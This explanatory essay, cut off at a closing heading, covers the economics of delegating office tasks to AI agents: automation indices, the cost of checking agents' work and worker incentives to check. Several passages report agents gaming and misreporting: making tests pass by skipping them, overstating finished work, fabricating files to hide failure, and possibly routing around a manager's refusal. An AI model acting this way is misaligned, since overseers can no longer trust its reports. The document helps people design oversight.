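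Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2020), in *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence at the System Level*, use his work to predict that the first organisations to adopt AI will be modular ones, where one part can change without disturbing the others, and where a mistaken prediction by the AI does little harm. Amazon's product recommendations meet both conditions. Customers can ignore a bad suggestion, and the warehouse ships whatever they order, as it did before. Software that transcribes radiologists' dictation also qualifies, because radiologists can see and correct its mistakes quickly.

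To test the intuition, Agrawal and colleagues built a model in which one manager receives an AI prediction and several colleagues plan around what that manager usually does. Acting on the prediction gains *α* but upsets the colleagues' plans. There are *K* decision-makers in all. Each colleague knows how to fit in with the usual action with probability *q*, and fitting in is worth *γ*. The manager should ignore the prediction if

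$$\alpha \leq q(K-1)\gamma$$

Suppose that a sales manager could gain £10,000 by following a forecast, that each colleague's coordination is worth £3,000, and that *q* is 0.8. With four colleagues, the disruption costs £9,600, so the manager should follow the forecast, but with five it costs £12,000, so the manager should ignore it. Receiving useful forecasts more often would not change the decision, because the gain and the disruption always occur together.

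Bresnahan's prediction does not hold in every version of the model. If there are at least two unusual situations in which a wrong response would be costly, AI that tells them apart can be worth most to organisations with closely connected parts and a lot at stake, because it lets everyone prepare for the same situation. In a hypothetical example, Amazon ships goods before customers order them. Recommendations and deliveries would have to work as one system, and Amazon would have to collect an unwanted parcel after every mistake, but sufficiently accurate predictions could make this worthwhile. Bresnahan's prediction may therefore describe the first adopters better than later ones.

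In the payments office, his two conditions separate tasks that Perrow's grid grouped together. Invoice matching is modular and its errors cost little, so a firm should delegate it early. Changing bank details is just as modular, but an error is expensive. There is also a problem with applying the prediction to agents. Amazon's recommendations are low-stakes partly because the customer decides whether to buy, and an agent that places the order itself removes that protection.

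### Messy jobs

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks the connections between tasks will protect many jobs from automation. His example in Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) is the head of engineering at a factory, who hires people, buys machines, decides where they go, and negotiates with both workers and bosses. These tasks affect one another and depend on local knowledge, so he considers the job extraordinarily hard to automate.

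*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or take it over, leaving the person with the other. The job shrinks if the tasks are cheap to separate (a weak bundle), but the person keeps the whole job, with AI as an assistant, if separating them is expensive (a strong bundle).

In *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, Garicano uses travel agents as an example of a weak bundle. Customers could easily book their own flights online, and US employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak. Those who remain plan more elaborate trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

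According to the essay, three things make a bundle stronger:

- Unpredictable demand. A customer's simple question may turn out to involve a much harder problem. A manager at a Chinese customer-service firm told one of Garicano's co-authors that switching constantly between AI and human staff would cost too much.
- Learning from one task to the next. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
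- Shared responsibility for the result. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it can be hard to tell whose mistake caused a failure.

The second of these matters for safety as well as for jobs. A clerk who matches a supplier's invoices every week learns how that supplier writes and when it usually asks for money. If an agent takes over the matching, the clerk may become worse at spotting a fraudulent request to change the supplier's bank details, a task that the firm had not delegated.

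Garicano also argues that some work requires authority. On a building site, the electrician and the plumber may need the same wall on the same day, and the contract may not cover it. Someone has to decide, and the others accept the decision partly because that person can be sued or sacked for it. AI currently has no such standing, though Silicon Continent allows that new institutions could give it some. The same argument applies to payment approvals after the merger, where someone with authority must still impose even excellent rules.

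Mess alone is not enough to protect a job from automation. *May Your Job Be Messy*, journalist Peter Coy's report on a talk by Garicano, gives the example of a receptionist whose visitors all want different things. A kiosk may still replace the receptionist because each request is easy. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of the same talk, adds that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking. AI may also weaken the bundles by making coordination easier. Garicano's account is therefore more useful for explaining why a highly exposed job might survive than for predicting which jobs will.

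Garicano et al. and Demirer et al. both start from the cost of splitting up work. Garicano et al. emphasise that a person may keep tasks that AI could do, while Demirer et al. emphasise that AI may take steps that a person would do better. The result probably depends on the hardest step. If the agent can do that step tolerably well and the firm allows it to, the agent may do all the work. If not, a person may keep that step and the work around it.

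### Adding risk to exposure

The models so far treat the cost of errors as a general condition, but Gao and Huang scored it for each piece of work. They took 2,087 "detailed work activities" from O\*NET, which are smaller than tasks, such as "Examine crime scenes to obtain evidence". Four language models then scored how feasible each activity is for AI and how bad a failure would be.

The feasibility scale runs from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means that a person has to take part, 1 means that the firm's IT staff would have to connect the language model to older systems or hardware, 2 means that the model needs tools such as web search, and 3 means that it can do the activity with text alone. The risk scale runs from 1 to 5, where 1 is an easily corrected typo, 2 is a wrong internal email, 3 is the loss of one client, 4 is legal action or a major safety incident, and 5 is danger to life, the loss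 of a licence or bankruptcy.

Gao and Huang averaged the four models' scores, rounded them to whole numbers, and converted each pair into an automation index between 0 and 1.

| Feasibility | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper defines the index as the probability that AI will do the activity without any human involvement within one to three years. But it later calls the index a measure of relative vulnerability and warns against treating it as a forecast of how much work will disappear. A score of 0.7 therefore indicates greater vulnerability than 0.5, but should not be read as a 70% chance of automation.

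The scales give plausible results for the payments office. Matching invoices would probably score 2 for feasibility, because the agent needs access to files, and 2 for risk, which gives an index of 0.7. Changing bank details would also score 2 for feasibility, but a £100,000 loss might score 4 for risk, which gives an index of 0.3. The index therefore separates the two tasks, as Bresnahan's conditions do.

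### From activities to occupations

A task usually contains several activities. Gao and Huang cite Kremer's O-ring argument and give the task the lowest score of any activity in it:

$$A(t) = \min_{d \in t} A(d)$$

*A*(*t*) is the score of task *t*, and *d* stands for each of its activities. If three activities score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, the task scores 0.3. The mean, 0.6, would suggest that AI could take over most of the task, even though one part will probably need a person.

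For an occupation, they add up the scores of its tasks, giving more weight to the tasks that O\*NET rates as more important:

$$\text{OAI} = \sum_t w_t \, A(t), \qquad w_t = \frac{m_t}{\sum_{s} m_s}$$

OAI stands for occupational automation index, *m*<sub>t</sub> is the importance of task *t*, and the denominator is the total importance of all tasks in the occupation. If an occupation has three tasks with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, its index is 0.15 + 0.21 + 0.20 = 0.56.

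The minimum rule is a rough version of the O-ring argument. If the scores were probabilities and the activities were independent, the chance of automating all three in the first example would be 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Without independence, the chance could be higher, but no higher than the minimum of 0.3. The rule also gives a task with one activity at 0.3 the same score as a task with ten such activities.

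Tasks within an occupation can depend on each other as much as activities within a task do, but the index averages them, so Gans and Goldfarb's objection to adding up tasks applies to it. Scoring a task by its lowest-scoring activity, however, can hide useful work. In the dispute with the old supplier, drafting an offer might score 1.0 and deciding what to offer might score 0, so the whole task would score 0. That score is correct if no person may be involved, but an office that only wants a draft couldn't tell from it that the drafting can be delegated.

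### Which occupations score highest?

Of the 923 occupations, 41 (4.4%) have an index of 0.60 or more, 408 (44.2%) fall between 0.30 and 0.60, and 474 (51.4%) score below 0.30. These are shares of occupations, not of workers, so an occupation that employs millions counts the same as a rare one.

Data scientists score highest at 0.71, followed by editors (0.70), mathematicians (0.69), typists (0.68), data entry keyers (0.65) and creative writers (0.64). These jobs differ greatly in how routine they are, but they all consist mainly of work with text, numbers or images on a computer, where the models rated most mistakes as correctable. Dishwashers, roof bolters in mines and oral surgeons have the lowest score, zero.

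The low scores have more than one cause. Washing dishes requires a body but is rarely dangerous, while surgery can kill the patient. This difference matters when forecasting safe delegation because better robots would make dishwashing easier to delegate without making surgery any less dangerous.

### What the experts thought

Gao and Huang asked 31 experts to rate 100 of the activities. Eleven worked in technology and twenty in management, law, ethics or human resources. The sample deliberately included many activities on which the four models had disagreed about the risk. These were the average risk scores:

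| Agreement among the models | Activities | Models | Technology experts | Management and risk experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 49 | 3.80 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| Slight disagreement | 17 | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| Strong disagreement | 34 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 2.86 |

The experts' feasibility rankings were close to the models', with a correlation of 0.88. For risk, the correlation was only 0.57 for the technology experts and 0.53 for the managers. Where the models disagreed strongly, the managers' average risk rating was 0.35 higher than the models'. Gao and Huang interpret this gap as people rating risk higher because they would have to answer for a failure.

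That may be part of the reason, but the experts were not always more cautious. Where the models agreed, both groups of experts gave lower risk scores than the models. The human averages generally cover a narrower range, possibly just because averaging many opinions pulls the scores towards the middle. The researchers had also briefed the managers on current AI before the managers began.

Gao and Huang left the models' scores unchanged, arguing that the formula already penalises risk and that raising the scores would count it twice. This choice can greatly affect an individual activity's index. If the models give an activity an average risk of 3.2 and a feasibility of 3, the risk rounds to 3 and the index is 0.7. Adding 0.35 would raise the risk to 3.55, which rounds to 4, and the index would fall to 0.3.

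### How far to trust the index

The values in the conversion table are the weakest part of the method, because Gao and Huang set them by hand. They call the values heuristic and suggest that insurance and settlement data could replace them. When they recalculated the index with more permissive and more restrictive values, the order of the occupations barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. This makes the ranking more credible than the 4.4% figure, which depends directly on the values. But all three versions used the same scores from the same models, so the test did not check whether those scores were right.

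The four models were small and dated from 2024. The largest, Qwen2.5, has 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the smallest, Llama 3.1, has 8 billion. They were used to estimate what agents could do in 2026, although their training ended before those agents existed. The experts' agreement on feasibility is some reassurance, but Gao and Huang expect the feasibility scores to need revising within six to twelve months.

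The feasibility scale is a questionable guide to agents. Only work that needs no tools can get the top score, so an activity that requires them cannot have an index above 0.7, even if an agent does it perfectly. A firm that has already connected an agent to its accounts has overcome much of the difficulty that the scale measures.

The index cannot provide evidence that dangerous work will stay with people, because its formula assigns zero to every activity with a risk of 5. Gao and Huang acknowledge that they built this restriction in, and neither of the alternative versions, as they describe them, removes it. The restriction may be a reasonable guess about what regulators and insurers will demand, but a firm under pressure to cut costs might delegate such work anyway, and the index would then be wrong about the activities where accidents are most serious.

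The risk score also covers only the size of a failure, while the expected loss depends on how often the agent fails and how likely someone is to notice in time as well.

The risk scale also omits reversibility, apart from mentioning easily fixed typos at the bottom. Suppose an agent pays a regular supplier £5,000 twice. The office can deduct the money from the next invoice. If the agent instead sends £5,000 to a fraudster, the money may be gone within hours. Both errors could count as a minor financial loss, with a risk of 3. Dayos, the firm that scored requests to its help desk, would have distinguished between the two errors because it asked separately whether anyone could undo an error.

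An organisation can also change the risk by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent may prepare payments but the bank holds them until the next morning, a clerk has time to cancel a false one. O\*NET describes the activity in the same words with or without this hold, so its index would not change.

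## When can people afford to check an agent's work?

An organisation can have people check an agent's work as well as limit what the agent can do. But checking costs money, and an organisation that repeats everything its agent does saves nothing by delegating.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this trade-off into a condition. A firm can safely automate task *i* only if

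$$c_A(i) < w \quad \text{and} \quad c_H(i) < B$$

Here *c*<sub>A</sub> is the cost of having an agent do the task, and *w* is the cost of having a worker do it. The cost of having a person check the result is *c*<sub>H</sub>, and the verification budget *B* is the most the firm will pay for that check. As with a proof that a program can check, nobody has to understand how the agent reached its result.

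In the invented figures for the payments office, each change of bank details that an agent makes carries an expected loss of £100. Suppose that phoning the supplier first would catch nine in ten of the errors that now get through. The call would then save an expected £90 and cost about £5 of a clerk's time. An invoice match carries an expected loss of only £2, so an equally effective check would save £1.80, the cost of about five minutes of the clerk's time. The office can easily afford to check changes of bank details, but it may have to leave most invoice matches unchecked.

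### What makes checking expensive

Catalini and colleagues give the cost of checking as

$$c_H(i) = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

In this formula, *w* is the checker's wage, *t*<sub>fb</sub> is the time until the quality of the work becomes known, and *S*<sub>nm</sub> is the checker's experience. A programmer learns about a compiler error within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. The manufacturer would face a similar wait after making the old supplier an offer, even if a manager could read the offer quickly. The wait counts as a cost because someone remains responsible for the outcome in the meantime.

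Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often judge work without waiting for the outcome, but experts also charge more. If a specialist has twice a clerk's experience and earns three times as much, the specialist's check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to pay for expert checking mainly where failures would cost the firm itself a lot, as in healthcare and finance.

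### Four zones

The two halves of the condition divide tasks into four zones. Each has an example from the manufacturer.

| | Checking costs less than the budget | Checking costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Agent costs less than a worker | Safe Industrial Zone: changing bank details, with a phone call | Runaway Risk Zone: settling the dispute with the old supplier |
| Agent costs more than a worker | Human Artisan Zone: unpacking a delivery and counting the parts | Pure Tacit Zone: winning managers' support for the merged approval rules |

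In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm has a reason to delegate a task but no affordable way to check the work. Not every task in the zone is dangerous. If checking an invoice match took ten minutes, the check would cost more than the £1.80 it was worth, so invoice matching would fall into the zone even though its expected loss is only £2. A forecaster therefore still has to ask how much harm an unchecked error would do.

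### The measurability gap

Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than workers *m*<sub>A</sub>, and the share that people can afford to check *m*<sub>H</sub>. The difference is the measurability gap:

$$\Delta m = m_A - m_H$$

The gap is only a rough guide to how much work goes unchecked, because the two shares may cover different tasks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents are cheaper for 60 and people can afford to check 60, but only 40 are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet a firm would want to delegate 20 tasks that it could not afford to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the unchecked tasks as the real source of risk. If agents became cheaper for 90 tasks while people could afford to check only 50, at least 40 would go unchecked.

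They expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps making agents cheaper, while checking depends on human time and experience. Delegation may also reduce the supply of experienced people. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so a firm that gives this work to agents trains fewer future checkers. Experts who correct agents also produce data that developers can use to automate more of the experts' work.

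This forecast follows from the model's assumptions, and the evidence for it is indirect. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% in August 2026. Fewer junior jobs could eventually mean fewer people who can check work well, but these figures do not measure the quality of checking. The forecast is most convincing for work whose results take years to appear. When software can test the result, as it can for many programs, cheaper computing also makes checking cheaper.

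### A check can come too late

An affordable check does not help if the damage is already permanent. If the clerk phones the supplier the day after the agent has paid a fraudster, the call still costs £5, but the money may be gone. The third condition for safe delegation is therefore that someone must finish the check while the organisation can still undo the action. One way to ensure this is an approval gate, which makes the agent wait for a person's consent before acting.

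Catalini and colleagues count delay as a cost, but the length of the delay matters less than whether the office can still undo the action. An office may be able to recover a duplicate payment from a regular supplier after three weeks, but may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster after ten minutes.

### Who pays for the harm?

A firm decides how much to spend on checking an agent's work based on its own losses, which may be much smaller than the harm to others. Suppose an agent answers customers' emails and occasionally reveals one customer's details to another. The expected harm to customers is £3 per email, but the firm expects to pay only 20p per email in fines and compensation. It will not spend £1 to check each email, even if the check would prevent nearly all the harm.

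Catalini and colleagues make the same objection to relying on firms' budgets. In their model, a firm that has already decided how much work to give to agents chooses the budget that minimises

$$C(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)(1-s_v(B))\,L_a$$

*C*(*B*) is spending on checks, *L*<sub>a</sub> is the amount of work agents do, and *s*<sub>v</sub> is the share of that work people can reliably check. *τ* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the agents follow human intentions, and *ℓ* is the price the firm pays for the resulting harm. If *ℓ* is zero, the firm has no financial reason to check anything. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would raise *ℓ* and therefore the budget for checks.

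The condition therefore predicts what a firm will consider safe better than it predicts what is safe for everyone. People forecasting accidents should look closely at work where agents are cheap and outsiders bear most of the harm.

### Will the worker do the checking?

A check that the firm can afford may still not happen, because the person who has to do it may have other priorities. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who makes two choices. The worker decides how likely they are to delegate a task, *d*, and how much effort to put into checking the AI's work, *s*. Both run from 0 to 1. The chance of success is

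$$p(d,s) = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

The worker succeeds alone with probability *p*<sub>w</sub> and the AI with probability *p*<sub>a</sub>. The first term covers tasks the worker does by hand, and the second covers tasks the AI gets right. The third covers tasks where the AI fails, the worker notices with probability *φ*(*s*), and the worker then redoes the task successfully.

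In their main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker delegates every task, the chance of success is

$$0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.75 \times \phi = 0.65 + 0.2625\,\phi$$

Delegation matches the worker's own success rate of 75% only if the worker catches about 38% of the AI's errors. Catching 60% raises the success rate to about 81%, and catching all of them raises it to 91%. An AI that is worse than the worker can therefore still improve the results if the worker catches enough of its errors.

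These figures assume that the worker is as good at the tasks the AI fails as at any others, but both may fail at difficult tasks. If the worker could do only half of the tasks that the AI got wrong, they would have to catch 57% of the errors to do as well as they would alone. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which the worker rejects a correct result and then gets the task wrong.

### Why a worker may check too little

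In the same example, the worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so success is worth 14 units more than failure. For the employer the difference is 26. The employer also counts only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Checking costs the worker *s* units, and the share of errors caught is

$$\phi(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + 2\alpha s}$$

where *α* is the worker's skill at checking. Consider a worker with a skill of 0.3, for whom doing the task by hand costs 2 units of effort. The payoffs in the table are gains or losses compared with doing it by hand.

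| | By hand | Delegates, no checking | Delegates, checking effort that suits the worker (0.56) | Delegates, full checking effort (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | n/a | 0% | 25.2% | 37.5% |
| Chance of success | 75.0% | 65.0% | 71.6% | 74.8% |
| Worker's payoff | 0 | +0.60 | +0.79 | +0.72 |
| Employer's payoff | 0 | −2.00 | −0.50 | +0.18 |

The worker does best by delegating the task and checking the AI's work with a little over half of full effort. At that level of checking, the employer would be better off if the worker didn't have the AI. Delegation would be worthwhile for both of them if the worker checked with full effort, but the worker has no reason to do so. This is because the worker has less to lose from a failure than the employer does, not because the worker is careless or mistaken about the AI.

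Moving to full effort leaves the worker 0.07 units worse off and the employer 0.68 units better off, so the employer could resolve the disagreement in this case with a small reward for thorough checking and still come out ahead. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards lead more workers to check, but the employer has to be able to observe the checking. Paying people for the time they spend on reviews might only encourage them to keep a review open without checking the work.

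Misplaced trust makes the problem worse. A worker who wrongly believed that this AI succeeded 75% of the time would see no reason to do any task by hand and less reason to check the AI's work.

### Sudden switches

The model predicts that workers will change their behaviour abruptly. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the level of delegation, *d*, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. The worker therefore does the work manually, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks.

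Suppose a worker can hardly ever spot the AI's errors, and delegating lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units. The worker will do the task by hand if that takes 1.3 units of effort, but will delegate it without checking if it takes 1.5, and the success rate will then drop from 75% to 65%.

Improving the AI can therefore make the finished work worse. If the AI succeeded 60% of the time, delegating would take this worker 2.1 units of effort, so they would still do a task by hand if it took 1.7 units. If the AI improved to 65%, they would delegate the task, and their success rate would fall by ten percentage points.

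Better checking skills can have a similar effect. Someone who needs 1 unit of effort to do the task works by hand until their checking skill reaches about 0.35. They then start delegating everything and catch about 35% of the errors. Their success rate falls to 74%, and the employer ends up slightly worse off. If the worker's skill improves further, the employer comes out ahead.

Real changes would probably be less abrupt. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount of delegation, some workers delegate part of the time and the switch becomes gradual. A firm also employs people with different skills, who would not all switch at once. Even so, a manager who tests an agent while staff are still checking it carefully could misjudge how it will perform a year later.

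### How many errors do people catch?

This model depends on *φ*, the share of errors that the checker catches. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate it from an experiment in which 33 clinicians diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Their worked example is one clinician who saw 38 cases and succeeded in a case only by being right about all 14 conditions. Alone, the clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases and the AI in 36.8%. With the AI's predictions, the clinician succeeded in 39.5% and spent about a third less time on each case.

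By the model's formula, this clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and needed to catch 28% to do as well as they did alone. But these estimates rest on small differences in the number of correct cases, which was 17 for the clinician alone, 14 for the AI alone and 15 for the clinician with the AI. One more correct case with the AI would have doubled the estimated catch rate to 19%, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. The method is useful, but this result is weak evidence about clinicians in general, and weaker still about people who supervise agents through long tasks.

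Supervising agents may be hard partly because people don't recall many kinds of failure until they see examples. *Babysitting AI Agents* asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure relevant to the study, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds it examined. When participants read example scenarios, every kind was familiar to at least one of them from experience. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Staff who rely on memory to know what to look for will probably miss problems that they would catch with a checklist that includes examples.

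People who had experienced a failure also rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. This may be because experience teaches people what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so the survey may make some failures look easier to catch than they are.

Agents' own reports can mislead a checker too. In one Reddit post that the study paraphrases, an agent reported finishing 15 files, but the user later found that it had not properly updated one of them. One participant had learned to review the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

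### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people get worse at overseeing agents the more they do it. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. People who see the agent's answer first are more likely to agree with it. Over time, people who no longer do the work themselves may also lose the skill they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators get less practice at handling failures as a machine works better.

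Mitchell and colleagues did not test overseers themselves. Some of the research they review is about older kinds of automation, and some relies on users' own accounts of losing concentration. This evidence makes it likely that people will check less over time, but it doesn't show how fast that will happen in a given office. In terms of Huang's model, *α* may fall after a firm delegates, so an agent that was worth using in the first month might not be by the twelfth.

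Developers could make the decline harder to see by training agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to sound confident. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but do not show that it has happened.

Their most useful proposal for a forecaster is to plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the checker finds. If a clerk finds 30 of 50 planted false invoice matches, the office can estimate that *φ* is about 60%, and can repeat the test later to see whether it has fallen. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult for failures that nobody has yet noticed. The office must also remove any planted errors that the clerk misses.

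They also suggest that people record their own answer before seeing the agent's, and regularly do some of the work without AI. Both practices would reduce the time that delegation saves, which may be worthwhile for bank details but hardly for an invoice match whose check is worth £1.80.

### Checking a sample

Catalini and colleagues expect organisations to check only a sample of agents' work as its volume grows. Sampling is better at catching repeated errors than isolated ones. Suppose the payments office checks one invoice match in ten, chosen at random, and the clerk recognises every error in the sample. Nine in ten isolated errors will get through. But if the agent misreads a rule that applies to 500 invoices, the clerk will find the problem after about ten of them on average. Sampling therefore gives good protection against the £200,000 loss that a repeated mistake could cause, provided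 someone stops the agent promptly.

With only 200 changes to bank details a year, the office can phone the supplier about every change for £1,000, which would reduce its expected loss from £20,000 to £2,000. Checking only a sample would be a poor safeguard, because a single missed fraud could cost £100,000.

### Can another AI do the checking?

An AI checker can read every invoice without getting tired. If it costs 2p per match and catches only a tenth of the errors that would otherwise get through, it prevents an average loss of 20p per match. So it can be worth using even when it is much worse than a person at catching errors, as long as people don't check less because of it.

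Catalini and colleagues worry that firms will replace human checks with AI, and that the AI checker will make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and each of two AI checkers misses 20% of them. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, only four errors get past both. But if the second checker misses 80% of the errors that the first one missed, 16 get through. Testing each checker separately would give the same result in both cases, so the firm might believe that only four errors had got through when 16 had.

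They represent this danger with a penalty that multiplies the rate at which AI-checked agents drift from human intentions. They assume the penalty is large but do not measure it, so a firm cannot use their model to work out how much to discount an AI's approval. Human checkers can also share blind spots. For example, two clerks may both believe the same convincing email from a fraudster.

A checker with different evidence is likely to help more than one that only uses a different model. For a change of bank details, a second language model would read the same email as the first, while a phone call would provide new information. Replacing the call with an AI check that caught half of the remaining errors would save £5 of a clerk's time per change but raise the expected loss from £10 to £50.

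### When the output looks acceptable

A check of the final output can also miss problems in how the agent worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that tests before deployment had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring that covers the model's whole sequence of actions.

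Checking an agent's actions can reveal shortcuts that aren't visible in the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* paraphrases another Reddit post, in which a user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass and the agent marked them to be skipped. Someone who looked only for failures in the test results would have found none, but the change to the code showed what the agent had done.

Agents may also conceal that they could not do a task. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by, for example, fabricating files or giving unsupported results. They suggest testing for this by asking an agent to summarise a deliberately deleted file and seeing whether it reports that it can't.

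Incomplete work can be even harder to recognise. If the payments office asked an agent to search ten years of invoices for overcharges and the agent found only three, a clerk could confirm that the three were real and still not know how many the agent had missed. The office would have to search some of the invoices itself, or plant a few overcharges before the agent began.

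## Why do agents fail at simple tasks inside organisations?

After a merger, a company has to work out the service date of each employee who joined from the other firm, which is the date from which it counts their length of service. This is easy for anyone who has the facts, but the facts may be scattered across a staff handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, some of the information may be confidential, and a deadline makes it important to ask people in the right order.

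*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between technical and organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who already has a clear goal, the necessary inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to find or reconcile the goal, inputs and authority, or get them from other people. A complex engineering problem with a complete specification is technically hard but organisationally simple. Giving a hospital patient a routine dose of medicine is technically simple, but it is organisationally hard because the nurse must wait for a physician to order it and a pharmacist to check it.

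The number of people involved in a task is a poor measure of its organisational difficulty. Adding up sales figures from 20 branches is easy if each branch sends its own total. Two departments can find it harder to agree a delivery date if each keeps changing its plans in response to the other.

### Six sources of difficulty

Barres and colleagues draw six dimensions of organisational work from organisation theory and economics. The service dates could involve all of them:

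- Interdependence. The task relies on other tasks, or they rely on it. The pensions team cannot calculate anyone's pension until the personnel office has settled the service dates.
- Information. Other people or systems hold what the task requires, the sources conflict, or someone knows the answer from experience but cannot easily put it into words.
- Authority. Someone else has the right to decide or approve. This formal authority can differ from real authority, which is effective control over a decision and often comes from knowing more. A director may sign off the dates but accept whatever the benefits administrator recommends.
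- Timing. Success depends on when things happen. If the consultant takes a week to reply, someone should write to the consultant first.
- Incentives. The people involved may want different outcomes. An employee may gain from an earlier date that costs the company money.
- Changing conditions. Lawyers may amend the merger agreement when the personnel office has already settled half the dates.

Several of these dimensions also apply to changing a supplier's bank details, which is routine work in Perrow's classification. The supplier has the information needed to tell whether a request is genuine, a fraudster wants the office to accept a false one, and the office has to find out which it is before the next payment.

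Barres and colleagues use three forms of interdependence that the sociologist James Thompson distinguished in 1967. In pooled interdependence, people work separately and their results contribute to a common outcome, as when clerks in five regions each process their own region's invoices. In sequential interdependence, the output of one task is the input to the next, as when one clerk matches an invoice and another pays it. In reciprocal interdependence, each task's output feeds into the other, so the people doing them have to keep adjusting to each other. Redesigning payment approvals after a merger is likely to be reciprocal, because any change to one company's rules may require a change to the other's.

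Thompson thought common rules were enough to coordinate pooled work, but sequential work needed plans and schedules, and reciprocal work needed continual mutual adjustment, which takes the most effort. Perrow classified tasks by the exceptions that arise within them, so a task he would call routine can still depend heavily on other tasks.

### What benchmarks leave out

Barres and colleagues surveyed 522 prominent benchmarks to find out how often AI tests include these conditions. They took the benchmarks from two industry indices, papers highlighted by leading AI conferences, and the model announcements of five large AI companies. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the paper behind each benchmark and record which dimensions its creators claimed to include in the tasks, environment or grading.

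| Dimension | Benchmarks that claim to include it |
|---|---|
| Information | 66 (13%) |
| Changing conditions | 45 (9%) |
| Incentives | 44 (8%) |
| Timing | 34 (7%) |
| Authority | 27 (5%) |
| Interdependence | 19 (4%) |
| At least one of the six | 118 (23%) |

Only 81 benchmarks (16%) reported a separate result for any of the dimensions. In the rest, a failure such as not getting approval would show up only in the overall score. The benchmarks also rarely resemble an office. Colleagues hold the necessary information in just four of them, and only two of the 19 with interdependence involve colleagues in an organisation. The other 17 use simulated customers, human collaborators or other players in a game.

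The exact percentages depend on a language model's reading of papers, which may not describe everything in the tasks. When the researchers repeated the labelling for 40 benchmarks, the two sets of labels for what each benchmark was said to include agreed 94% of the time. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which publishes its own benchmark research, and Barres is also the lead author of τ²-bench, which the paper uses as an example. The gap is narrowing, since 33% of the benchmarks published in 2026 are said to include at least one dimension, compared with one of the 49 published before 2023.

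A forecast based on benchmark scores therefore usually assumes that someone has already prepared the work. Suppose an agent calculates 98% of service dates correctly when it has the right documents, but can obtain those documents for only 60% of employees. It will get about 59% of the dates right, apart from lucky guesses, while a benchmark that supplied the documents would give it 98%. Even tests based on real professional work can have this problem. According to Barres and colleagues, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do, because the agent works alone and is given all the materials.

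An organisation could fix this by having a clerk collect the documents and resolve the contradictions before the agent starts, but for the service dates that would leave the agent very little to do.

An agent does little harm if it reports that a merger agreement is missing, but if it uses the date in the handbook without mentioning the gap, employees may receive the wrong benefits for years.

The survey shows that benchmarks seldom test these conditions, but it doesn't show that agents handle them badly. Some evidence that they do comes from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini when the agent had to guide a customer through steps instead of carrying them out itself. Both models are from 2025, so the size of the drop is probably out of date.

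Agents that get better at organisational work would not necessarily become safer. Barres and colleagues distinguish the ability to find information and coordinate with others from proper conduct, such as respecting confidentiality and other people's right to decide. An agent that is good at finding the right person to ask may also be good at finding someone to approve a request its manager has refused.

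### Can new information overturn finished work?

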